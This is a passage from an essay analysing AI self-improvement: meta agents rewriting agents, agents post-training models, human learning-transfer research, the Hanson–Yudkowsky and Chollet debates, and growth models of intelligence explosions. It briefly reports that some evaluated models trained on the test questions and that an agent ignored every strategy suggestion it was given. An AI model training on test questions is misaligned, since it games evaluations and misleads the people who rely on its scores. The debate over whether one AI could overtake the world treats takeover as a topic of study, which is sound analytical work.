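Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned something general. They gave a meta agent a starting task agent, and it generated up to 50 new versions of that agent while itself staying unchanged. The researchers chose the best version on one set of tasks, then measured how much higher it scored than the starting agent on another set. They call this gain improvement@50, or imp@50.

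The new subject was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent sees a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines, then chooses one of four grades. Its score is the share of grades that match those of human experts.

From each of the five earlier runs, the researchers took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations. They transferred the whole program, only its task agent, or only its meta agent:

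| Transferred from earlier runs | imp@50 in the five runs, lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Only the task agent | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Agents from the customised older system also had a median gain of 0.0. The meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit, so the hyperagents carried over a method for improving agents more than any knowledge of reviewing papers or training robots. Every run with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.54, while runs with no transfer gained at most 0.13.

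The size of the 0.63 gain is misleading, because much of it probably came from fixing the answer format and writing a reasonable prompt. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and the underlying model may have been able to grade quite well. Random choices among the four grades, in the correct format, would score about 0.25. A grader written by people, with one long prompt and some code to extract the grade, scored 0.67.

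The original meta agent usually failed to fix the same fault in 50 attempts, so the transferred meta agents had learned something useful. But a broken agent made their advantage much easier to see than a working one would have. When Zhang and colleagues started a transferred meta agent with the human-written grader and ran it for 200 rounds, the test score rose only from 0.67 to 0.70. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

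### What the meta agents had learned

In the earlier runs, the meta agents had added several tools for their own use. One was a performance tracker that recorded every version's score and compared the average of the latest five with the average of the previous five. Another was a persistent memory for conclusions and plans. In one note, a meta agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths.

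Other additions checked whether answers were skewed toward one option. At one point, a reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After a meta agent detected and corrected the bias, accuracy rose to 63%. Some meta agents also planned according to how many rounds were left, making large changes early and cautious ones near the end.

Most of these tools would work on any task that produces a score. They resemble the law of large numbers in the human studies, a specific rule that applies to many problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the tracker and the memory, based on reading the code. They did not remove the features one at a time, so a simpler habit, such as looking at the test results before changing anything, might explain most of the gain.

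How far the skill transferred depends on which agent we consider. For the task agent, designing rewards for a robot and grading a proof have little in common. The meta agent's job hardly changed, because in both cases it edited Python code with the same tools and read similar files of results. By Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, this is near transfer, even though it produced gains in a distant subject. The result doesn't show whether the same meta agent could improve a different kind of system, such as one that changes a model's weights or waits months for results.

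Improvement procedures can also become too specialised. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a system that rewrote its method of learning while controlling a simulated robot. In one of its two attempts, it filled the method with operating instructions for that robot. The revised method stayed general only because the researchers had written a check requiring it to work for any robot. The system got better across tasks, but the experiment could not establish that the new method was better than the old one.

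### Faster progress or a higher ceiling

The strongest claim in *Hyperagents* is that improvements from one subject might compound in the next. To test this, the researchers ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time letting the meta agents keep rewriting themselves. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640 (confidence interval 0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for runs that began with the original agent. The difference was not statistically significant.

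Zhang and colleagues point out that gains are harder to make at higher scores, and take the result as support for the possibility that improvements compound. A simpler explanation is that transfer gave the system a head start, which sped up progress without clearly raising the score it could eventually reach. The frozen transferred meta agents had reached about 0.63 within 50 rounds. With four times as many rounds and the freedom to revise their own methods, the transferred hyperagents finished only about 0.01 higher. The runs that started afresh developed their own meta agents and almost caught up.

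This test was poorly suited to detecting compounding, though. If no scaffold can raise the model's grading accuracy much above 0.7, both groups will end up with similar scores however good their meta agents are. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all their settings, and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause.

The frozen model is another likely cause, since a scaffold can only make better use of what the model can already do. The model may also determine whether self-improvement works. *Dalek* (2026) describes STOP, an earlier program that repeatedly rewrote its own improvement code. STOP's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

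### Separating a better improver from a better agent

Rising scores don't show that a system is getting better at improving itself, because the agent and its improver change together. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that both score zero. Any improver would raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver works on the second, the later one will look much better, although the two improvers are equally good.

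A swap test checks whether a later improver is better than an earlier one by giving both the same starting agent and the same budget. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four had run this test.

The experiment that transferred only the meta agent comes close to this standard. The original and transferred meta agents started with the same task agent and had 50 rounds each, though one could use more resources per round than the other. But the experiment compares only two points in the process. To demonstrate compounding, researchers would need a series of swap tests in which each new improver beat the previous one by a growing margin.

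*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison with agents that do AI research tasks, such as training models and designing algorithms. The system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days and accepted seven. On four benchmarks that had not guided the search, the final agent matched or beat one that people had developed over two years. One of these benchmarks involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the practice tasks.

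The researchers then had an agent from the middle of this run rewrite research agents, and compared it with the human-built agent that had done this before. Each had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code. The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent approached its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to settle whether it was faster. Matching a strong human-built improver is respectable, but it doesn't show that getting better at research tasks made the agent better at improving research agents.

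The number of accepted rewrites is also weak evidence of progress. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a system tests 99 useless changes and accepts each one that sets a new record, it will accept about four because of independent random errors in the scores. The main AIDE² run accepted seven, and two further runs accepted two and four, an average of 4.3. The results on new benchmarks are therefore much better evidence that the agent improved.

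In some systems, the apparent gains disappear on closer measurement. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) covers 16 runs of two methods for evolving agents. By the methods' own scores, performance rose by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When the researchers retested the same agents on the same tasks, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

Even real gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 evolved agents, all of which could do some tasks they had previously failed but could no longer do others they had managed before. Another study, cited in *Dalek*, found that evolving a scaffold did not consistently beat spending more computation on each task when the budgets were equal.

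Designing an agent from scratch is also hard for current systems. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a limited time to build agents for five kinds of task. The agents they built rarely matched those designed by people.

### Agents that train other models

Systems that rewrite scaffolds leave the model alone, but agents can now also post-train language models. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 attempts from a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a model. They separate strategy, meaning the training method, the source of data and the order of stages, from execution, which covers settings, data formats and debugging. This divides any shortfall into two parts:

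total gap = (best possible score − best score with this strategy) + (best score with this strategy − actual score)

Suppose the best possible score is 90, the chosen strategy can reach at most 70, and the agent gets 65. Better execution can add only 5 points, and the other 20 require a different strategy.

The agents almost never changed strategy between consecutive training runs, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 pairs (2.1%). Their initial choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began with supervised fine-tuning of all the model's weights, while Codex usually chose a method that needs less compute because it trains only a small part of the model. Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution, although by their own count about a third of the attempts never started training.

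They then tried to find out what was missing by having an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, train a small model. They gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of skills and a second agent that diagnosed problems. The agent closed 75.1% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's trained version with this help, and 48.6% without it. It followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On a programming test, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it, even though it had recorded in its journal that fine-tuning had stopped helping.

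Human advice before training changed the agent's strategy, but the agent then stuck to the new one just as firmly. Advice partway through training worked better. For each of three tests, the researchers copied an unfinished run and told the copy to switch to a particular strategy. The copy always finished ahead of the original, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it always kept its existing strategy. People in the capital-punishment experiment likewise ignored a general instruction to be unbiased but benefited from a specific one. The comparison between the agent's two instructions is biased in favor of the specific one, however, because that instruction also told the agent what to do.

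Lim and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out a different strategy but don't decide to reconsider their current one. The evidence that agents miss opportunities comes from only one copied run per test, and the researchers chose both when to change strategy and which alternative to try. Staying with a strategy can also be sensible when there is time for only a few training runs. Opus 4.6 is also no longer a leading model. The researchers rejected three newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, because their results varied too much or because the models trained on the test questions.

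A scaffold can make an agent try something different without relying on the model to start the change. The final agent in Srikanth and colleagues' main run follows a rule that every five steps it must try to improve the best solution with another strategy. AIDE² found this rule without human help. But the strategies are broad styles of working, such as conservative or aggressive rewriting, so switching between them is a much smaller change than replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

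## Where the comparison between people and AI systems holds and fails

The case for expecting a plateau assumes that reflection in AI systems resembles the kind of training that rarely transfers in people. Some obstacles to transfer affect both people and AI systems. Others come from limits of the human brain, and developers can change the corresponding limits in AI systems, as can the systems themselves to some extent.

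### Obstacles that people and models share

People and models both struggle to improve without feedback on whether they were right. People learning software benefited from their mistakes only when the task revealed those mistakes, and in the checklist experiment by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro barely improved until it received feedback on what it had missed. This obstacle comes from the task more than from the learner. A person or a model can run a program to see whether it works, but neither can run a similar check on a plan for reorganising a company. A larger or faster system would face the same shortage of feedback, though it might learn more from the little it got.

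People and AI systems can also look more capable than they are because they have learned the form of a test. People who train on n-back tasks improve mainly at other versions of n-back, and language models can gain many points just by learning the required answer format.

The third shared obstacle is knowledge that goes unused. Most students did not think of applying the general's story to the tumour, and in the runs Li and colleagues examined, most agents never opened or mentioned their own skill files. This is easier to fix in an AI system because a scaffold can insert a note into the prompt or require a check before every submission, which nobody can do for a person outside a laboratory. However, the scaffold still has to pick the right note.

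### Herd's case for human-like metacognition

If unused knowledge is a large part of the problem, teaching models to manage their thinking could bring large gains. Seth Herd (2026) argues in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* that such skills account for much of the difference between language models and competent people. His examples include checking progress on a complex question, recalling provisional conclusions before changing topic, and making the best case against a favoured answer. Much of the skill is remembering to do these things at the right moment.

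Herd thinks people overlook these skills because practice has made them automatic. People rarely write them down, so the text used to train models contains few examples. His main evidence is a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, which compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent more time thinking about how to proceed. The models could do this too but often didn't. On loosely structured problems, which call for more strategies, the models used fewer, and they repeatedly checked claims they had already verified.

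Herd concludes that developers could gain a lot fairly easily. But in the same study, prompting models to use the most helpful kind of thinking improved some results substantially and made others worse almost as often. The study covered open models such as DeepSeek-R1, and Herd expects newer models to have somewhat better metacognition.

The best objection, from a reader of Herd's essay, is that metacognitive skills may be as narrow as any others. If what a system learns carries over only partly to new situations, so should what it learns about monitoring itself. Herd's own review supports this. Researchers can detect signals inside reasoning models that indicate whether an answer is correct, but these signals don't carry over very well between topics. People's self-monitoring also seems to vary with their expertise.

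Herd replies to another reader that much of metacognition is general-purpose, and gives the example of asking what it would take to finish a task. Herd and the reader may each be right about different skills. A habit like recording results before changing anything works in most subjects, and meta agents that improved other agents had developed habits of this kind. Judging whether an answer is correct requires knowledge of the subject, and the models that Yax and colleagues trained to do this relied instead on consistency when the questions were unfamiliar. So Herd's proposal might make models better organised in every field, but it would probably leave many of their confident mistakes uncorrected.

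### What an AI system can change that a trainee cannot

Someone in a memory experiment can learn new strategies, but they can't add brain tissue or install a different way of learning. AI developers can make the equivalent changes, and agents can make some of them. Only some of these changes count as reflection:

| Possible change | In people | In AI systems | Does it come from reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
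| New strategies and notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New connections or weights | Yes, through practice | Yes, through training | Yes, if the system trains on its own attempts |
| A new procedure for reviewing work | Partly | Yes, by rewriting the scaffold | Yes, in a few systems |
| A new learning algorithm | No | Yes | Seldom so far; developers usually design it |
| A larger network or more computing power | No | Yes | No |
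| Exact copies of a trained learner | No | Yes | No, but copying can spread what reflection found |

The clearest difference between how people and AI systems reflect is that once a program rewrites its review procedure, it runs the new one every time. A student can also adopt a better way of studying, but has to remember to use it.

Building a larger network is a different route to improvement. Forethought's definition of recursive self-improvement includes both an AI improving its own files and an AI building an entirely new system. That definition is reasonable for studying the pace of progress, but human training resembles only the improvement of an existing system, and building a more capable system doesn't show that the old one learned anything.

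Most current improvement combines these routes with human work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what "self" refers to in "recursive self-improvement". By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. Claude could contribute this much without learning from its own past attempts, so a limit on reflection would not be a limit on AI progress.

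A developer can install a trained model or a useful note on thousands of machines, whereas each person who wants to know statistics has to study it. Copying gives more machines the same skill but doesn't extend it to new tasks, as transfer would, so a thousand copies of an agent that has learned only to fix bugs can still only fix bugs. However, developers can train separate copies in different subjects and have them work together, which makes the group versatile even if nothing transfers between its members.

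AI systems also practise far more than people do. The n-back trainees in Redick and colleagues' experiment practised for about 13 hours at most. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 problems from each domain. At ten minutes per problem, a person would need about 6,700 hours to finish one set, or more than three years of full-time work. Yet the model trained on mathematics got worse at law, medicine and finance, so more practice doesn't guarantee wider transfer.

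### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the mechanism of thought

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how much it matters that an AI could change its own mechanism. Their blog posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mainly debated whether a single AI could improve quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks.

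Yudkowsky traced any achievement through five levels:

1. The problem itself, such as building a bridge.
2. Knowledge, such as how gravity works.
3. Knowledge about how to find knowledge, such as the scientific method.
4. The algorithms of the brain.
5. The process that built those algorithms, which for people was natural selection.

Over the past ten thousand years, people have greatly improved their knowledge and methods while their brains stayed roughly the same. But if an AI writes a better version of the algorithm it uses to store its own memories, it can install that version, so its solution to an ordinary problem changes how it thinks about the next one.

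Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on the amount already there, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. He didn't think an equation this simple could describe a self-improving AI. He expected such a system either to stop improving almost at once or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range of conditions producing anything in between. His example of a system that stops was a compiler that makes other programs run faster. It can speed itself up by running on its own code, but only once. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving.

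On this scheme, most current reflection works at levels that people can already reach. An agent that writes notes adds to its knowledge, and one that rewrites its scaffold changes its methods, but neither changes the underlying network. Training a model on its own corrected work does change the network, but through many small adjustments to the weights, whereas Yudkowsky imagined an AI that understood its algorithms and redesigned them. Results from note-writing agents, whether good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about a system that could invent a better way of learning.

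Hanson doubted that a new design would be worth so much. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the mass of small modular ones. He gave the example of New York, whose layout dates from the age of horses. Few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert, he argued, because a city's value comes mostly from many people doing many specific things. AI Impacts, a research group, says he similarly sees intelligence as a collection of many tools that are not fully general.

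Hanson also cited the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He calculated that if an AI found twenty deep insights and each doubled its effectiveness, it would become about a million times as effective (2²⁰), which he thought was nowhere near enough to overtake the world.

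Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and have almost all the same brain areas, yet nobody can explain to one that Paris is the capital of France. He concluded that a modest change in how the brain works had made an enormous difference. He also dismissed Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, because he thought it stored sentences without understanding them. Hanson answered that the flaws in human thinking show that better designs exist, but not that anyone will find them quickly, just as someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without learning how to build a car.

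Language models support part of each side's view in the 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson argued that machines would somehow have to acquire the vast store of material in human heads, and language models acquire much of it through pretraining on human writing. But they do so through a general learning method, as Yudkowsky would have wanted, without people entering the facts by hand.

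If Hanson is right that ability consists mostly of specific tools, then narrow transfer is normal for both people and machines. Narrow transfer still wouldn't make AI progress slow. Hanson mainly disputed that one project would leave the others behind, and he accepted that if developers shared their content, the whole AI sector "might grow very quickly".

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on general intelligence

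The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method can outperform chance across all possible problems, and he observed that real minds are specialised for their own species' way of life. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He argued that intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone would be like speeding up one conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

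Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem was that the real world contains patterns, so some methods can work much more widely than others. He gave the example of predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the flips so far:

probability of heads = (heads + 1) / (flips + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives 151/227, or about 67%. The fixed method does well only with coins that come up heads about 73% of the time, while Laplace's rule adapts to any bias. But if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule keeps predicting about 50%, whereas a person will soon spot the pattern. So a person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, even though neither could beat chance in a completely random world.

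The example shows that one learner can be more general than another, and why this may not help a system that improves by reflection. No number of coin flips will turn Laplace's rule into one that detects alternation, so someone has to replace the rule. Practice improves performance within the limits of a learning method, and performing well on a wider range of tasks requires a better method. Unlike people, who have little power to replace their learning method, an AI system might be able to replace its own, but most of the experiments on reflection did not include this option.

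The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet later made a similar distinction, comparing skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. An agent that reuses a stored note is travelling on an existing road. It would be building a new one if it found a way to learn subjects it previously couldn't.

Dependence on situation is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience with a new body or task, but pointed out that this might take three days rather than three decades. AlphaGo Zero, an AI system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, surpassed the best human players in three days. But Go is an easy case for self-improvement because the rules determine who has won every game. AlphaGo Zero's speed is therefore little evidence of how fast AI systems can learn in fields without such perfect feedback.

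Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve exceptional power over the world, which suggested to him that their environment holds them back. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have nearly the same brain. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who studied the cleverest chimpanzees would conclude that no human could walk on the Moon. This is a good reason not to treat the best human as an upper limit, but it doesn't show that intelligence increases along a single scale. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects such a scale. It argues that an AI's excellent results on one type of task don't justify assuming broad ability, and that failures at seemingly obvious tasks don't by themselves disprove outstanding general intelligence.

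The most important disagreement for AI research concerns bottlenecks. In the podcast clip *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky also allows for bottlenecks. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. Even that requires that no more than about 2% of the original working time goes on things that do not speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. Yudkowsky expected such researchers to choose smaller experiments. Which of the two is closer to the truth therefore depends more on how much of AI research consists of waiting than on the nature of intelligence.

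### Science as accumulated improvement

Chollet's main example of a self-improving system was science, which uses old discoveries to make new ones. He had already argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) that science advances at a roughly constant rate despite rapidly growing resources. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold in 50 years. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

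To explain this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each able to put in the same total effort, and chose the discoveries with the greatest combined impact. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and applied it to an AI that researches AI. If each discovery is worth only a fixed fraction of the one before, the AI's total knowledge approaches a limit, even though it keeps working at a nearly constant speed.

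The simulation doesn't support this conclusion. In an exponential decline, the third researcher would have scored about 120 instead of 246. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are much closer to growth with the square root of total effort, where four times the effort produces twice the impact. Suppose knowledge *K* equals *c*√*E*, where *E* is the total effort so far, and the AI's effort per year is proportional to its knowledge, so d*E*/d*t* = *aK*. Then d*K*/d*t* = *ac*²/2, which is constant, and the AI would make steady progress until it had used up most of the discoveries in the field. Chollet said he had not gathered data to test his model.

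Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had not accelerated recently. He blamed bureaucracy, and noted that every new scientist has to start learning from scratch. He also cited the exponential growth of the world economy as evidence that self-improving systems don't always advance linearly. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, since there is no agreed unit for the importance of a discovery.

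Science has kept advancing without making individual scientists much better at thinking in general. Graduate study in chemistry, for example, did not improve statistical reasoning. But a chemist can run a statistical test with software someone else wrote, and read results from instruments without knowing how to build them. Writing, equipment and institutions let each person benefit from knowledge they never acquired. So a community can improve its methods over centuries even if training transfers narrowly within each person.

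A large group of AI agents with shared code and notes has a similar structure, and may lose less when its members communicate. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, and he suggests that people combine their thinking poorly because speech is slow. Some evidence also suggests that AI research differs from Chollet's picture of science. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

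But besides storing and sharing ideas, scientists run experiments and repeat one another's work, which exposes some mistakes. Agents can share a wrong lesson as easily as a right one, and the AI graders in Alexander's experiment barely penalised most of the planted faults. To accumulate knowledge as scientists do, a community of agents would need tests that don't depend on the agents' opinions of one another's work.

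## When self-improvement compounds and when it levels off

Suppose a round of reflection raises an agent's score by 10 points, and every later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 20 points however long the agent continues. If each gain were nine-tenths of the previous one, the total would approach 100. These numbers are only an illustration, but the same rule holds whenever gains shrink by a constant ratio:

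total gain = first gain / (1 − ratio)

A model that keeps revising its answers follows this rule too, as long as it fixes and breaks them at constant rates.

The ceiling is hard to predict from early rounds. After two rounds, the agents in these examples have gained 15 and 19 points. Chance could easily produce that difference on a small test, yet one agent will eventually gain five times as much as the other. Real gains are also less regular than those in the examples. In Schröder's Lua experiment, the second gain was about a third of the first, the third was three-quarters of the second, and the fourth was a quarter of the third.

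Gains can shrink forever without the total approaching a ceiling. If the *n*th round adds 10/*n* points, the first two gains are 10 and 5, as in the halving example, but the total grows without limit. It passes 50 points in round 83 and 100 points after more than 12,000 rounds.

### The growth equation

None of these agents gets better at improving itself. To model compounding, economists use an equation in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

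change in A per year = k × A^r

Here A is the system's capability or efficiency, k sets the initial speed, and r determines how strongly progress feeds back into further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, which produces exponential growth. The yearly gain less than doubles if r is below 1 and more than doubles if r is above 1.

With A starting at 1 and k at 0.5 a year, the equation gives these values:

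| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The curve in the last column has a vertical asymptote at year ten, so it passes every finite value before then. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. People who use such models think the equation could describe a long stretch of progress before some limit applies. The three curves are almost the same after one year, so you couldn't tell from a short record of progress which one a system was on.

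The first column is not a plateau. Its growth rate falls from 50% a year to 25% by year ten, but A keeps rising and would reach about 161,000 after a century. Forecasters often say that progress "fizzles" when r is below 1, which can give the false impression that it stops. To produce a ceiling, the equation needs another term that slows growth as A rises, as in this version for r = 1:

change in A per year = k × A − k × A² / K

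While A is far below the ceiling K, the second term is tiny and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel out and growth levels off. If an agent can rewrite its scaffold but not its model, the model probably determines K.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Ord derives r from a 1995 model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on how advanced the technology already is:

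change in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ represents how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by about a quarter.

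Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and A is their efficiency, meaning how much research work they do with a given amount of computing power. If C is the total computing power, the research labour available is L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

change in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, everything before the last A is constant, so this is the growth equation again with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research labour, which on its own would make progress 1.5 times as fast, but ideas also get harder to find, which cuts that speed by about a quarter. The net effect is a growth rate about 15% higher. If β were 0.8, r would be 0.8 and each doubling would lower the growth rate by about 13%.

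Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simpler example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model grows without limit as the eight-month mark approaches. Progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. In another of the report's examples, successive doublings take roughly 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a thirtyfold improvement in under a year.

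Published values of r are easy to confuse because researchers define it differently. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define r as λ/β. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 under either definition, but with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, their r is 1.5 instead of 1.2. They also point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because physical limits will make further improvement harder.

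Estimates of the exponents are rough. Chan and colleagues average results from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of what duplicated effort would cause. Researchers may sometimes help each other that much, but it is at least as likely that the historical data mix up the effects of more researchers and more computing power.

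The equation also assumes that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of engineers today could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because making changes, testing them and learning from the results takes time. Trammell therefore adds a limit, which better tools can raise, on how much research can usefully happen at once. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

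Copies of an AI system could be easier to coordinate than people, but they tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins would have.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but self-improvement happens in rounds, because a system has to finish a new version before that version can help with the next one. This difference matters most when growth is fast. If the yearly change in A is A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one year under the continuous equation. If the system instead completes one round a year and adds A² each time, A reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A always remains finite.

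Ord proves that when progress comes in rounds, A has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, continued forever, add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

A 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff meets both. In it, computers double in speed after two years. Because they also do the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But rounds that keep getting shorter don't always fit into a finite time. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total time grows without limit, just as the total of the 10/*n*-point gains did.

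Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the length of the *n*th round shrinks as 1/*n*, there is no asymptote, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If it shrinks slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, there is an asymptote even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to A. The agent whose gains kept halving fails the second condition, so it would gain no more than 20 points even if it completed infinitely many rounds in a day.

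Many kinds of reflection have this problem. An agent may be able to rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but Ord expects repeated rewrites with the same model to soon stop producing much improvement. The hyperagents described earlier levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Building a better model can raise the limit on improvement, but each round takes much longer. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more, and Ord notes that a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Developers can shorten some of these rounds, but probably can't reduce them to almost no time.

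Growth can still become very fast when rounds have a minimum length. If every round improves a system by 10%, four rounds a year multiply A by about 1.46, and 40 rounds a year multiply it by about 45. Growth is faster than exponential while the rounds shorten, and becomes exponential once they reach their minimum length. Ord considers this a plausible course for an intelligence explosion, followed by a plateau as the system approaches some other limit.

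Rising growth rates therefore don't show that an asymptote is approaching. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, A would still be finite on every date. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether an asymptote is coming either, because both of Ord's conditions depend on all later rounds. He recommends tracking how long the rounds take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

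### Where transfer enters

The step L = C × A assumes that any gain in A brings an equal percentage gain in research labour. If A measures efficiency at research, this is true by definition. But if A measures skill at whatever the system practises, the assumption depends on how well that skill transfers to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead assumes that a 1% rise in A increases the research work from each unit of computing power by η%. The exponent then becomes r = 1 + λη − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, growth accelerates only if η is above two-thirds. A system might improve quickly at its practice tasks and still have a low η because little of the gain carries over to research.

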